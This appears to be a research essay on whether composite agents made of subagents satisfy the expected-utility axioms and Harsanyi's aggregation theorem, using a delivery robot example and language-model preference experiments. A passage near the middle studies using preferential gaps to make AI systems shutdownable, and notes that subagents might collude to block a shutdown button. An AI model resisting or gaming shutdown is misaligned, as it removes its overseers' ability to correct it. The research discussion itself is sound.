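A reader defended the merger by arguing that agents with linear utilities would gladly accept it. If either agent could turn out to be easier to supply, the merged agent can give all the cake to whichever one is, so each gets nothing half of the time and slightly more than twice as much otherwise. If the agents instead value extra cake less the more they have, maximizing an equally weighted sum of their utilities would divide the cake between them anyway. Ngo agreed but thought the deal would be fragile. Each agent would have a reason to exaggerate how hard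 it is to supply, the loser would want to leave, and an ally of Alice could distort the division by offering cheap food that only she may eat.

The other main reply was that agents who merge will want an efficient result, and an efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo answered that the agents may be unable to build the efficient whole. If separate agents control separate decisions, their actions will sometimes conflict. The remedy is to put one of them in charge on condition that it respects the others' interests, but once in power it has little reason to do so.

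Another participant described how two AI systems could establish trust by jointly supervising the construction of a successor, checking its code, and handing over their resources to it. Ngo objected that this works only if the code contains a readable utility function, which a neural network lacks. Even with readable code, an agent could gain from changing its own goals before the deal, for instance by making itself furious whenever it gets no cake. The participant also worried that if expected-utility maximisers merge more easily than other agents, the others will be under pressure to become maximisers before they understand what they want.

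### Coalitional agency

Ngo's *Coalitional agency* (2024) proposes an alternative in which an agent is a coalition of subagents that cooperate and compete. The agent's goals are subagents that look after their own interests, including their own survival. They bargain with another goal, that of making the agent's goals more systematic. Outside pressure affects their bargaining positions but doesn't dominate. A subagent that is simple by later standards can keep its influence because it secured an agreement early on, much as a childhood ambition can shape an adult's life.

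Ngo presents all this as speculative in the 2024 essay. He rejects independence because of Garrabrant's argument but leaves open which axiom should replace it. He also admits that nothing obvious forces later versions of an agent to keep commitments that earlier, less capable versions made. His best suggestion is that an agent that breaks its past self's promises has no reason to expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now.

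In 2025 he proposed that subagents would bargain over a procedure for making decisions rather than over the decisions themselves, since they can't foresee every situation. The procedure should be *incentive-compatible*, which means each subagent does best by following it honestly. In the familiar example, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. His sketch for a whole agent uses a prediction market to combine beliefs, auctions to decide which subagent's plan to carry out, and voting to settle what counts as a good result. He suggests a random ballot for the voting, which picks each option with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

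If the robot's two subagents have one vote each and a ballot is drawn at random, the result is Diamond's coin toss. But suppose dividing the day gives each subagent a utility of 6, while a full day of either job gives 10 to one and 0 to the other. A random ballot between the full days gives each an expected utility of 5, so both would switch their votes to dividing the day. Ngo counts this kind of bargaining as an advantage, though he notes that it also rewards subagents for starting with extreme demands.

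One critic argued that a coalition like this is unstable, because the subagents could let a randomly chosen leader rule, and the result would be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Ngo answered that a random leader is very far from efficient. That is true in the example, where a random leader gives each subagent 5 and the compromise gives 6, but not when no good compromise exists. For example, two AI systems that each need at least 60% of the same resource can't both succeed. A sum-maximising successor would pursue whichever goal had even a slightly better chance, so the other system would refuse to merge, whereas both might accept a fair coin toss to choose the leader.

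Ngo's answer also counts only against a leader that ignores the other subagents, since a whole that maximises the equally weighted sum would choose the compromise too. Inefficiency is a reason not to appoint a random dictator, but it doesn't show that a coalition would resist becoming a weighted sum. To show that, Ngo has to rely on his points about trust and lying. Those points concern how agents reach an agreement, so they have much less force for modules whose designer wrote the rewards and can read them.

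### Disputes about words and disputes about behaviour

Some of these disagreements are about terms. One critic of Garrabrant says that a couple who bargain have a decision procedure, already known as Nash bargaining, and not preferences. But if we define the whole's preferences by its choices, a robot that maximises the product has preferences that are complete, transitive and continuous, and that violate only independence. Whether a robot that values coin tosses is irrational or has an extra term in its utility function is also partly a matter of words.

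Another defence of independence in the 2026 debate was actually an argument for reduction, the condition that only the final probabilities should matter. It held that a half chance of a gamble on apples and bananas is just a gamble on apples and bananas with smaller odds. The product satisfies reduction, since it is calculated from the final probabilities, so accepting reduction doesn't commit anyone to independence.

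The substantive disagreements are about what an agent will do, so one can test them by offering the agent a toss at a price. In the table, each of the robot's subagents has a 0.45 chance of success if the robot pays for a toss, and the robots that value fairness use the formula E1 + E2 + E1 × E2.

| Offer | Weighted sum, equal weights | Values fair chances and honours past tosses | Values fair chances and ignores past tosses |
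|---|---|---|---|
| A costly toss instead of a sure delivery | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| A second, costly toss after a free toss has picked delivery | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

A robot that maximises a sum but gets an extra 0.25 for the first toss makes the same choices as the robot in the middle column, so we can't tell from these offers whether the robot has given up independence or has a utility function that includes the toss. We can tell whether it will accept a smaller sum for the sake of fairness, and whether it will keep doing so.

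## What happens when the whole cannot rank every pair of options?

A robot that gives up independence for the sake of fairness can still rank any two lotteries. A composite agent might instead violate completeness, meaning that it cannot rank some pairs of options. For example, if the whole acts only on preferences that all its subagents share, it cannot rank two options when the subagents disagree about them.

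### Gaps and indifference

Suppose the robot has two plans. The road plan gives a 0.8 chance of delivery and a 0.2 chance of a charged battery, written (0.8, 0.2). The charger plan gives (0.2, 0.8). The robot changes its plan only if neither subagent loses and at least one gains. It therefore keeps whichever plan it starts with, because either switch would make one subagent lose.

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) describes a test that distinguishes this lack of preference from indifference. The test is to improve one option slightly and see whether the agent now prefers it. If the charger plan improves to (0.25, 0.85), an indifferent robot will switch to it from the road plan. The robot with two vetoes still refuses, because the chance of delivery would fall from 0.8 to 0.25. Thornley calls a lack of preference that persists after such an improvement a *preferential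 gap*. In his example, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

No utility function fits these preferences if we treat unranked pairs as ties. The road plan would need the same utility as both the original charger plan and the improved one, so the two charger plans would have equal utility. But both subagents prefer the improved plan.

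### A committee in which everyone has a veto

The alignment researcher John Wentworth studied such agents in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He argues that a committee of subagents that must agree on every change can't be led into a sure loss. Each change it accepts leaves every member at least as well off and some member better off, so no series of changes can bring it back to where it started with less money.

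However, the committee's final plan can depend on the order of the offers. If the robot starts with a poor plan, (0.1, 0.1), it switches to whichever it is offered first, the road plan or the charger plan, and stays with it.

Wentworth also argues the converse, that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over finitely many options. The committee prefers one option to another exactly when every member does. The smallest number of members needed is called the *order dimension* of the preferences. The order dimension is two for someone who prefers mushroom or pepperoni pizza to plain pizza, likes both toppings together best, and will not swap either single topping for the other. The argument shows that such a committee would make the same choices as the agent, but not that the agent has parts corresponding to the members.

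Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. Traders gain and lose wealth as prices move, so a market can return to its old prices but hold different assets, because different traders now have the money. The distribution of wealth is a hidden record of the market's path. The market won't reverse that path by itself, since the traders who gained would refuse. The robot's current plan plays the same role as the distribution of wealth.

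The argument covers only options without risk, and in 2019 Wentworth called the extension to uncertainty "a wide-open problem". Economists had already solved part of the problem for lotteries with known probabilities.

### Harsanyi's theorem without completeness

*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) builds on an earlier result about agents that cannot rank every pair of options. If such an agent satisfies the other expected-utility axioms, with a slightly stronger form of continuity, a set of utility functions represents its preferences. An agent that can rank every pair needs only one function. The agent with incomplete preferences ranks option p at least as high as option q exactly when every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected utility as q. If some functions give p the higher expected utility and others give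 q the higher one, the agent cannot rank the two.

Danan and colleagues allow gaps in the subagents' preferences as well as the whole's. They prove that Pareto indifference holds exactly when every utility function in the whole's set has the form

c + (a1·u1 − b1·v1) + ... + (am·um − bm·vm).

Here u_i and v_i are utility functions from subagent i's set, and a_i and b_i are nonnegative. A subagent can therefore count positively under one of its utility functions and negatively under another. If every subagent has only one utility function, u_i and v_i are the same, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum with weights of any sign.

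One of their numerical examples can be applied to the robot. Suppose the battery subagent can't decide whether charging is good or bad on a day when the parcel also arrives, perhaps because the battery is still hot from the trip. It then has two utility functions and their averages.

| Outcome | Delivery subagent | Battery subagent, charge is good | Battery subagent, charge is bad | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
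| Both | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Delivered only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Charged only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The whole's utility includes a bonus for doing both jobs, which Harsanyi's theorem rules out when both subagents can rank every pair of options. This utility is the delivery subagent's function, plus twice the battery subagent's "good" function, minus its "bad" one. Pareto indifference allows the bonus because the battery subagent is indifferent between two lotteries only if each of its functions gives them the same expected value. The battery subagent contributes two functions and the delivery subagent one, and with four outcomes, three independent functions leave no equations restricting the whole's utility.

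Danan and colleagues show that the negative terms disappear if the whole also satisfies Pareto weak preference, which covers rankings as well as ties. Each utility function of the whole is then a constant plus a weighted sum of one function from each subagent's set, with no negative weights. This rules out the robot's bonus. Between a coin flip over "both" and "neither" and a coin flip over the two single successes, the delivery subagent is indifferent, and the battery subagent ranks the second at least as high under both of its functions. Pareto weak preference therefore requires the whole to rank the second at least as high, but with the bonus the whole gives the first an expected utility of 2 and the second only 1.

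With a weight of 1 on each subagent, the whole can still value "both" at anything from 0 to 2. It can rank the pair that the battery subagent can't rank, in either order, or leave it unranked too. This part of the theorem needs a technical condition, which holds if finitely many utility functions can describe each subagent. Otherwise the whole's functions may only be limits of weighted sums of the subagents' functions.

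The robot may also be unable to rank some options even when its subagents can rank every pair, in which case it has a range of weights. Suppose the weight on delivery runs from 1.5 to 3 times the weight on charging. The robot gives up a sure charge for any chance of delivery above 2/3 and refuses any chance below 1/3. It can't rank a chance between those two against the sure charge. The committee with vetoes is the extreme case, in which the range includes every combination of non-negative weights.

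The same formulas apply if the robot's preferences are complete but an observer has only narrowed its weights to this range through tests. The observer can't predict the robot's choice when the chance of delivery is between 1/3 and 2/3, and could mistake this uncertainty about the weights for incomplete preferences.

### An agreement that closes the gaps

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that Wentworth's earlier conclusion was wrong, because a committee with vetoes may avoid sure losses but passes up gains that all its members want. They credit the objection to the alignment researcher Nate Soares.

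Suppose the robot will receive one of two equally likely offers tomorrow, a long trip or a long charge. The trip would raise the delivery subagent's utility by 3 and lower the battery subagent's by 1, and the charge would do the reverse. The robot has four possible plans, because it can accept or decline each offer.

| Plan | Delivery subagent expects | Battery subagent expects |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
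| Accept only the long trip | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only the long charge | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept either offer | 1 | 1 |

If each subagent decides when the offer arrives, one of them vetoes it, and both get 0. If they agree beforehand to give up their vetoes, both expect 1. The robot then acts like a whole that maximises the equally weighted sum, since either offer adds 2 to that sum. Any ratio of weights between 1:3 and 3:1 leads to the same choices, so these two offers don't fix the weights exactly. A wider variety of offers would narrow the range.

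In Wentworth and Lorell's own example, John and David must share a pizza. Strangers offer to replace it, and either person can veto a replacement.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gave up his veto, the pair could go from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy.

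The agreement may need a random element. Suppose John and David expect 10 chances to change mushroom to anchovy and 40 to change anchovy to pepperoni. If both vetoes disappear, David gains 2 ten times and loses 1 forty times, so he is worse off by 20. They can instead use a random draw that gives David a 1/4 probability of giving up his veto. On average, 10 pizzas then change from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. The net effect is 10 fewer mushroom pizzas, 10 more pepperoni pizzas and the same number of anchovy pizzas, and each person expects to gain 10.

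Wentworth and Lorell argue that this works whenever an agent's preferences are *strongly incomplete*, meaning that it prefers B to A but can't rank C against either. An agent with no such preferences can treat any other pairs it can't rank as ties, and a utility function then describes its choices between options without risk. They conclude that only a utility maximiser's preferences are stable, since any others give the agent a reason to sign a further agreement. They present this as a sketch rather than a full proof and note that bargaining over the terms could break down.

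If the subagents care about expected utility, they agree on the probabilities, and the robot can randomise, we can also reach the conclusion by applying the supporting-line argument to plans that cover every offer.

### Is refusing both offers a mistake?

The committee could defend its vetoes on the grounds that, whichever offer arrives, it doesn't prefer the result of accepting to that of refusing. Philosophers have debated this kind of defence. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, call the principle behind it *Statewise Maximality*. Under this principle, an agent need not rank one gamble below another if the first is certain not to give a result the agent likes less than the second's.

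They argue instead for *Stochastic Dominance*, under which an agent must prefer a gamble that gives it the same chances of better results. This can conflict with Statewise Maximality. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes holds the road plan and which holds the charger plan, and somebody then slightly improves the plan in the second envelope. The second envelope now offers the same chances of better plans, so Stochastic Dominance requires the robot to prefer it. But however the coin lands, the robot can't rank the plans in the two envelopes, so Statewise Maximality permits it to have no preference between them.

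*Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* raises a problem for judging gambles result by result. It considers a similar principle, that you shouldn't rank one option below another if the first never does worse, and argues that any plausible decision theory that allows incomplete preferences and includes this principle violates transitivity.

In the case of the two offers, both subagents have a higher expected utility if the robot accepts either offer than if it refuses both, so a whole that satisfies strong Pareto must prefer the plan of accepting either. Stochastic Dominance doesn't settle the case, because the robot can't rank a long trip or a long charge against refusing.

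### Can an agent keep its gaps without losing anything?

An agent can accept both offers without having complete preferences. Thornley had argued a few months before Wentworth and Lorell that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, the source of the money pumps described earlier, includes one that targets incomplete preferences. Suppose the robot has the improved charger plan, (0.25, 0.85), and picks at random when it can't rank two options. It might swap this plan for the road plan, then swap that for the original charger plan, (0.2, 0.8), which both subagents like less than the improved one.

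Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. The robot may still take the road plan, but it won't then take the original charger plan. Thornley proves that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can predict its own choices. He adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences could escape those arguments too.

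The committee with vetoes needs a different remedy because it misses gains. If it has the original charger plan and could swap first to the road plan and then to the improved charger plan, it vetoes the first swap and never reaches the second. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) addresses both problems by developing a rule for choosing without complete preferences from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015). Under this rule, the agent compares whole plans, rules out any that is worse than another available plan, and picks freely among the rest. At later steps, it also avoids plans it has already ruled out.

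With the two offers, this rule excludes refusing both, because accepting either offer is better for both subagents. The robot does not rank the other three plans against each other. It may accept both offers without a contract and without completing its preferences. When the long trip is offered, the robot ranks accepting it neither above nor below refusing, so it can follow its plan without acting against any preference. This is easier than keeping to an earlier coin toss, which requires the robot to pass up something it now prefers.

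Petersen proves that agents following the rule never accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain, even under uncertainty. Petersen also considers whether making many choices would gradually close the gaps in an agent's ranking, an effect called *trammelling*. If the agent doesn't foresee all its choices but no new options appear, the gaps stay open. New options can close some of them, but not all.

In a discussion below the article, Wentworth objected that an agent using this rule picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answered that the choice of plan was itself arbitrary. A mule that can't compare hay with water may walk towards the hay, and we can then predict that it will reach the hay, but it still doesn't prefer hay. If it faced the same choice again, it might go to the water.

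Both descriptions fit the robot. Once it has picked one of the three plans, some pair of weights explains everything it does with these two offers. If it picks a different plan the next time it faces the same choice, one fixed pair of weights may not explain both picks, and an observer could notice the mismatch.

This dispute matters for AI safety because Thornley wants to use gaps to make AI systems easy to shut down. If a system has no preference between being shut down early and running for longer, it may have no reason to spend resources on causing or preventing a shutdown. Wentworth pictures such a system as two subagents, one that prefers a shutdown button to be pressed and one that prefers it not to be. If they trade vetoes, the system might press the button in some situations and block it in others. Petersen agreed that such collusion looks like the main initial obstacle if designers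 build the gap out of subagents, but argued that a single agent can have incomplete preferences without containing subagents.

### What the agreement requires of a trained agent

Wentworth and Lorell's argument relies on foresight, binding agreements, randomisation and shared beliefs about which offers will come. The parts of a trained agent may meet only some of these conditions.

A subagent gives up its veto only if it expects later offers to make up for the loss. Wentworth and Lorell admit that their subagents look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They suggest that a designer or the training process could supply the foresight instead. If training rewards the robot with the sum of both subagents' utilities, refusing both offers gives a reward of 0 and accepting either gives 2, so training pushes the robot to accept. But this depends on the designer choosing the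 sum as the reward. Training that penalised any loss to the battery would preserve the battery subagent's veto.

*Binding agreements.* When the long trip arrives, the battery subagent would rather refuse it, because it loses 1 and gets nothing back that day. In a single network whose parameters are fixed after training, a habit of accepting both offers may bind the subagents, since there may be no separate step at which one could refuse. An agent made of separate modules that must each approve every action has such a step. If the battery module keeps learning and its reward depends only on the battery, it may learn to veto long trips again, unless vetoing them leads to fewer charges later.

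If 80% of the offers were long trips, the battery subagent would expect to lose 0.2 by accepting everything, so it would refuse the agreement. If it gave up its veto on only half of the long trips, chosen at random, it would expect to gain 0.2 and the delivery subagent would expect to gain 1. An artificial agent can easily do the randomising that this argument requires, since a program can generate random numbers.

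*Shared beliefs.* In the original example, each subagent gains from the agreement only if it thinks its favoured offer has a probability above 1/4. If each thinks its favoured offer has only a 1 in 5 chance, each expects to lose 0.2 and keeps its veto. Subagents that use the same forecasts would not have this problem. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might also solve it. If the subagent that gains 3 can pass 2 to the other, both gain 1 whichever offer arrives, whatever they believed.

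With such transfers, the subagents don't need foresight or a contract either, because both benefit as soon as the offer arrives. But the robot must have something it can move between subagents, such as time at the charger or priority on the next job. Without that or a way to bind its subagents to a contract, a robot whose subagents have vetoes could keep refusing both offers indefinitely.

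## Can the whole care about something no subagent cares about?

Pareto indifference rules out the robot with a bonus for doing both jobs, even though that robot satisfies the expected-utility axioms. Whether this is a problem with the robot or with the premise depends on whether an agent may care about something that none of its subagents care about.

Suppose the delivery and battery subagents have equal weights, and the robot adds 0.5 when both jobs succeed. Its utility is 2.5 if both succeed, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Now compare a coin flip between both jobs succeeding and neither succeeding (the *matched flip*) with a coin flip between only the delivery succeeding and only the charging succeeding (the *split flip*). Each subagent has a 50% chance of success in either flip, but the robot values the matched flip at 1.25 and the split flip at 1.

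### On whose behalf?

Harsanyi's reason for the premise was moral. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that a Pareto principle makes the evaluation of society depend only on its members' evaluations. The principle excludes what Harsanyi called "the separate interests of a superindividual state", and he later named it the individualism postulate. A government that preferred one policy to another when no citizen did would be serving something other than its citizens. Likewise, no subagent gains when the robot picks the matched flip, so it is hard to say for whom the robot picks it.

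If the whole cares about something no subagent cares about, it can also prefer an option that every subagent likes less. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, prove that a method of judging policies sometimes ranks a state of the world above another that everybody prefers if the method gives weight to anything besides individuals' utilities and is continuous in one good. Suppose two states give everyone the same utility, but the method ranks one above the other. If everyone gets a little more of the good in the lower-ranked state, and the amount is small enough, the ranking doesn't change, but everyone now prefers the lower-ranked state.

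For the robot, a small chance of "both" can serve as the good. If the split flip is changed to give a 0.1 chance of "both" and a 0.45 chance of each single success, each subagent succeeds with probability 0.55, so both subagents prefer it to the matched flip. The robot values this lottery at 1.15 and still picks the matched flip. It does so until the chance of "both" reaches 1/6, at which point its choice lowers each subagent's chance of success by about 8 percentage points.

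The economists Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang questioned whether the result is fully general without transitivity and independence, which they consider strong assumptions. Kaplow and Shavell replied in 2004 that this was irrelevant to the main point of their article. The objection doesn't apply to the robot, because the robot satisfies both axioms.

If a policy leaves every citizen worse off, that is a strong reason against it, but a designer who wants days on which everything gets done may not mind that both modules score lower on average. The moral argument therefore applies to subagents only if their interests matter in themselves or the whole exists to serve them. There is also a practical argument if the subagents have some power, because two modules that could veto the matched flip would both gain by agreeing to veto it.

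Some philosophers accept the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain but reject it for risky prospects, an objection that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list. The robot fits this position because it always prefers an outcome that is better for one subagent and no worse for the other, and it departs from its subagents only over lotteries. One can also argue that the subagents are indifferent only because they don't know how the coin will land. Suppose heads gives "both" in the matched flip and "delivered only" in the split flip, while tails gives "neither" and "charged only". The battery subagent would prefer the matched flip if it knew the coin would land heads, and the split flip if it knew the coin would land tails. But a defender of Pareto indifference can reply that the robot doesn't know either. The subagents' agreement doesn't rest on contradictory beliefs, as it does in a bet between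 parties who disagree about the odds, so the robot has no error to correct.

### More than the sum of the subagents

Hänni suspects that the human mind has preferences of its own but gives no example. Suppose a person has one part that wants a successful career and another that wants a happy family, and each is indifferent to the other's success. The person might dread a life in which both fail, and so prefer to be sure of one success. A utility of 1.5 for both successes, 1 for either alone and 0 for neither would fit. This person prefers the split flip, which guarantees one success, though neither part does.

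We could call this the person's own preference, or we could attribute it to a third part that wants life not to go completely wrong. Hänni's doubt is a problem for the theorem only if such a preference is sometimes the person's own. Otherwise, we just left a part off the list of subagents.

### Finding a subagent or inventing one

The same repair works for the robot if we add a third subagent with utility (1, 0, 0, 0), which values only the outcome where both jobs succeed, and give it a weight of 0.5. The robot's utility is then the weighted sum u1 + u2 + 0.5·u3, and Pareto indifference holds because the third subagent prefers the matched flip.

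The repair makes Pareto indifference too weak, because with three independent subagents and only four outcomes, every utility function satisfies it. Even a robot that wants exactly one job done, with utility (0, 1, 1, 0), satisfies it with weights of 1, 1 and −2.

Strong Pareto still rules out a negative weight, but choosing a different third subagent can also remove the need for one. If the third subagent wants both successes, the person who dreads total failure would have to give it a weight of −0.5. If it instead wants at least one success, (1, 1, 1, 0), all three weights are 1/2.

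Nor do the whole's preferences show which subagent was missing. At least three candidates fit the robot with the bonus, all with positive weights:

| Added subagent wants | Its utility | Weight on each original subagent | Its own weight | Chance of delivery worth a clean floor after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both jobs done | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The jobs to succeed or fail together | (1, −1, −1, 1) | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.8 |
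| Neither job done | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The last candidate opposes both of the robot's jobs. It still produces an apparent bonus for doing both, because the two original subagents have larger weights and the candidate subtracts nothing more once one job has succeeded.

The final column describes an experiment that could tell the candidates apart. Suppose the robot also has a subagent that wants a clean floor, with a weight of 1, and somebody removes the added subagent without changing the other weights. The robot should then give up a clean floor for a chance of delivery above the figure in the table. If removing any one part never has such an effect, there is no evidence that the added subagent exists.

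Adding a subagent is a discovery if there is evidence for it besides the leftover preference. A designer's records may list a module that checks whether the day's work is complete, or switching off a component may change behaviour in the predicted way. An added subagent is also better supported if it explains preferences that nobody used in choosing it. If someone gives the robot with ten jobs an eleventh subagent that wants all ten done, Pareto indifference still requires the whole's utility to satisfy 1,012 equations, which is a severe test.

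Adding a subagent is mere bookkeeping if it is defined only as "whatever the other subagents leave unexplained". Such an addition always restores the sum, which makes Pareto indifference true by definition. In the extreme case, one could list the whole agent as one of its own subagents. A line of code that adds 0.5 to the reward for doing both jobs isn't a subagent either, because it explains why the robot acquired the preference but has no preferences itself.

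### Subagents that care about each other

Pareto indifference can also fail when subagents care about one another, even if the whole cares only about its subagents' interests. Let a and b measure how well things go for subagents 1 and 2 by their own concerns alone. Subagent 2 cares only about itself, so u2 = b. Subagent 1 cares half as much about subagent 2 as about itself, so u1 = a + 0.5b. Adding the two utilities gives a + 1.5b, which counts subagent 2's interest one and a half times.

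Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, gives an example with two people. His numbers, with the people relabelled, are:

| Option | a | b | u1 | u2 | a + b | u1 + u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Y | 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 |

The sum of utilities favours Y. Ng thinks X is clearly better, and any rule that treats the two people alike and counts gains as good also ranks X higher, since 7 and 2 is better than 6 and 2. Ng rejects the reply that b deserves extra weight because somebody else cares about it, using the example of parents and children. When the law steps in against neglectful parents, it should make the child's welfare count as much as the parents', not more.

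With these two subagents, a designer can remove the double counting by giving u1 a weight of 1 and u2 a weight of 0.5, which makes the weighted sum a + b. Equal weights on utilities favour the interests of a subagent that others care about.

With three subagents, the correction may need a negative weight. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications*, Hänni's earlier post, describes two parents who consider buying their child an expensive toy. The toy is worth 10 to the child and costs each parent 9. Each parent cares about the child as much as about themselves, but not about the other parent, and the child is selfish. Buying the toy raises each parent's utility by 10 − 9 = 1 and the child's by 10, so all three want it, but their own interests add up to 10 − 9 − 9 = −8. This total equals the parents' utilities minus the child's, so an observer who maximises it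 gives the child's utility a weight of −1, which breaks strong Pareto. According to the post, this can't happen between two parties if neither cares more about the other than about itself.

The post also sketches a counterexample to Pareto indifference but gives no numbers. Suppose ten subagents each care about a central subagent as much as about themselves, and the central one cares a tenth as much about each of them as about itself. A deal raises the central subagent's own interests by 1 and lowers those of each of the others by 1. Each of the ten is indifferent, because −1 + 1 = 0, and so is the central subagent, because 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0. Yet the total of their interests falls by 9.

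A whole that adds up its subagents' interests refuses this deal, and so breaks Pareto indifference, but it refuses only for its subagents' sake. The argument that any violation must serve something beyond the subagents is therefore sound only if each subagent's preferences concern itself alone. The example depends on exact numbers. If the central subagent's concern for the others is slightly more or less than a tenth, the total of the interests is again a weighted sum of the utilities, though some of the weights are negative.

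Hänni sees reasons to accept the premise only when preferences rest on personal welfare. According to Ng, Harsanyi suggested in 1995 that social choices should ignore all preferences about what other people get, even altruistic ones. Ng thinks this goes too far. He distinguishes *minding*, where another person's fate changes how happy you are, from *concerning*, where you care about it without an effect on your happiness. If two people draw lots for which of them must die, most of us would hope that the one with a loving family survives, because the family's grief is real suffering. Counting that grief is not double counting, so Ng excludes only preferences that come from concerning.

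His distinction requires each party to have a welfare separate from its preferences, which a robot's module may not have. A designer can still separate the part of a module's reward that covers its own job from any part that covers other modules. *A Critical Consideration of Harsanyi's Preference Utilitarianism* (Kaneko and Nzitat 2007) builds a similar separation into the theory by giving each individual both private and ethical preferences. Private preferences combine into each person's ethical preferences, which then combine into society's. If each step is a weighted sum, so is the result, and we can see how many times it counts each private interest.

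*Harsanyi's aggregation theorem without selfish preferences* (1986) proves the theorem without assuming selfish members, but argues that the theorem then gives little support to average utilitarianism or to comparisons of utility between people. The restriction to self-regarding preferences matters to a designer who wants the weights to show how a composite agent treats each subagent's interests. Someone who only wants to predict the composite agent's choices can use the subagents' full utilities, if Pareto indifference holds for those utilities.

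### How training could produce such a preference

Suppose training rewards only what the robot achieves as a whole, giving 2.5 for a day when both jobs succeed, 1 when only one does and 0 when neither does. The robot can take a drawbridge, which is open to traffic half the time and leads to both the customer and the charger, or a road, where traffic always lets it reach exactly one of them, each equally often. The bridge is the matched flip and the road is the split flip. The bridge earns an average of 1.25 a day and the road 1.00, so training strengthens whatever led the robot to choose the bridge.

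Two modules that each predict one job's success would each score the bridge and the road equally. The preference for the bridge must come from somewhere else in the robot, such as the component that combines the modules' scores. But if that component receives only the two expected utilities, it can't learn this preference, because both routes give it scores of 0.5 and 0.5. It would need other information, such as which route each plan uses.

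A designer can therefore guarantee Pareto indifference by letting only the subagents' expected utilities influence the choice, including how the robot breaks ties. A single network trained on the robot's overall reward has no such restriction. It can learn to care about any combination of results that earns reward, even if no part of it represents that combination as a goal. Natural selection also acted on whole organisms. If human minds do have the preferences Hänni suspects, this might explain how they arose, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

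If the designer instead rewards each module separately for its own job and adds the scores, the robot will be indifferent between the bridge and the road. A designer who wants the bonus can add a third module that is rewarded only when both jobs succeed. If that module learns to pursue its reward, Pareto indifference holds because one subagent prefers the bridge.

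## Do trained AI systems meet the premises?

A designer who gives each module its own reward and adds up the scores builds most of Harsanyi's premises into the system. Developers instead train a language model as one network, first on a huge body of text and then on judgements of its answers. Only experiments can show whether the trained model has consistent preferences, or whether its parts have preferences of their own, and most experiments so far have tested the whole model rather than its parts.

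### Reading utilities from forced choices

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question in both orders, usually ten times.

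They then fitted a *Thurstonian model* to the answers. It assumes that each outcome's utility varies at random from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with its own centre and spread, and that the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility then. If outcome A's centre is one unit above outcome B's and both curves have a standard deviation of 1, the language model should pick A about 76% of the time. The centres serve as the language model's utilities.

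Mazeika and colleagues found that these utilities predicted new choices better in models that scored higher on a broad multiple-choice exam, their measure of capability. Preference cycles were also rarer in more capable models, and in the largest ones a random triple of outcomes had less than a 1% chance of forming a cycle.

Completeness is harder to test this way, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't decline to rank the options. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a stand-in and found that it rose with capability. When two outcomes were close, some models answered "A" whichever outcome had that label. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as indifference, and averaging over the two orders did make the utilities predict choices better. But a preferential gap would produce the same answers. Thornley's test of slightly improving one option could distinguish a gap from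 indifference.

### Are the choices linear in probability?

A ranking of outcomes that are sure to happen needs only completeness and transitivity. To test the expected-utility axioms, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries, such as equal chances of $100 and nothing, and estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices. They compared it with the probability-weighted average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The gap was smaller in more capable models. The same was true for events with unstated probabilities. For example, they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election with the average utility of wins by individual candidates.

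This is good evidence for linearity, because the two figures could have differed. The Thurstonian scale comes from how often a model picks one outcome over another, while a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale comes from choices between lotteries. A model could satisfy the four axioms and still fail the comparison if, for example, its choice frequencies depended on the square root of its utility. However, a small average gap can hide violations like Allais's, which show up only in particular pairs of lotteries.

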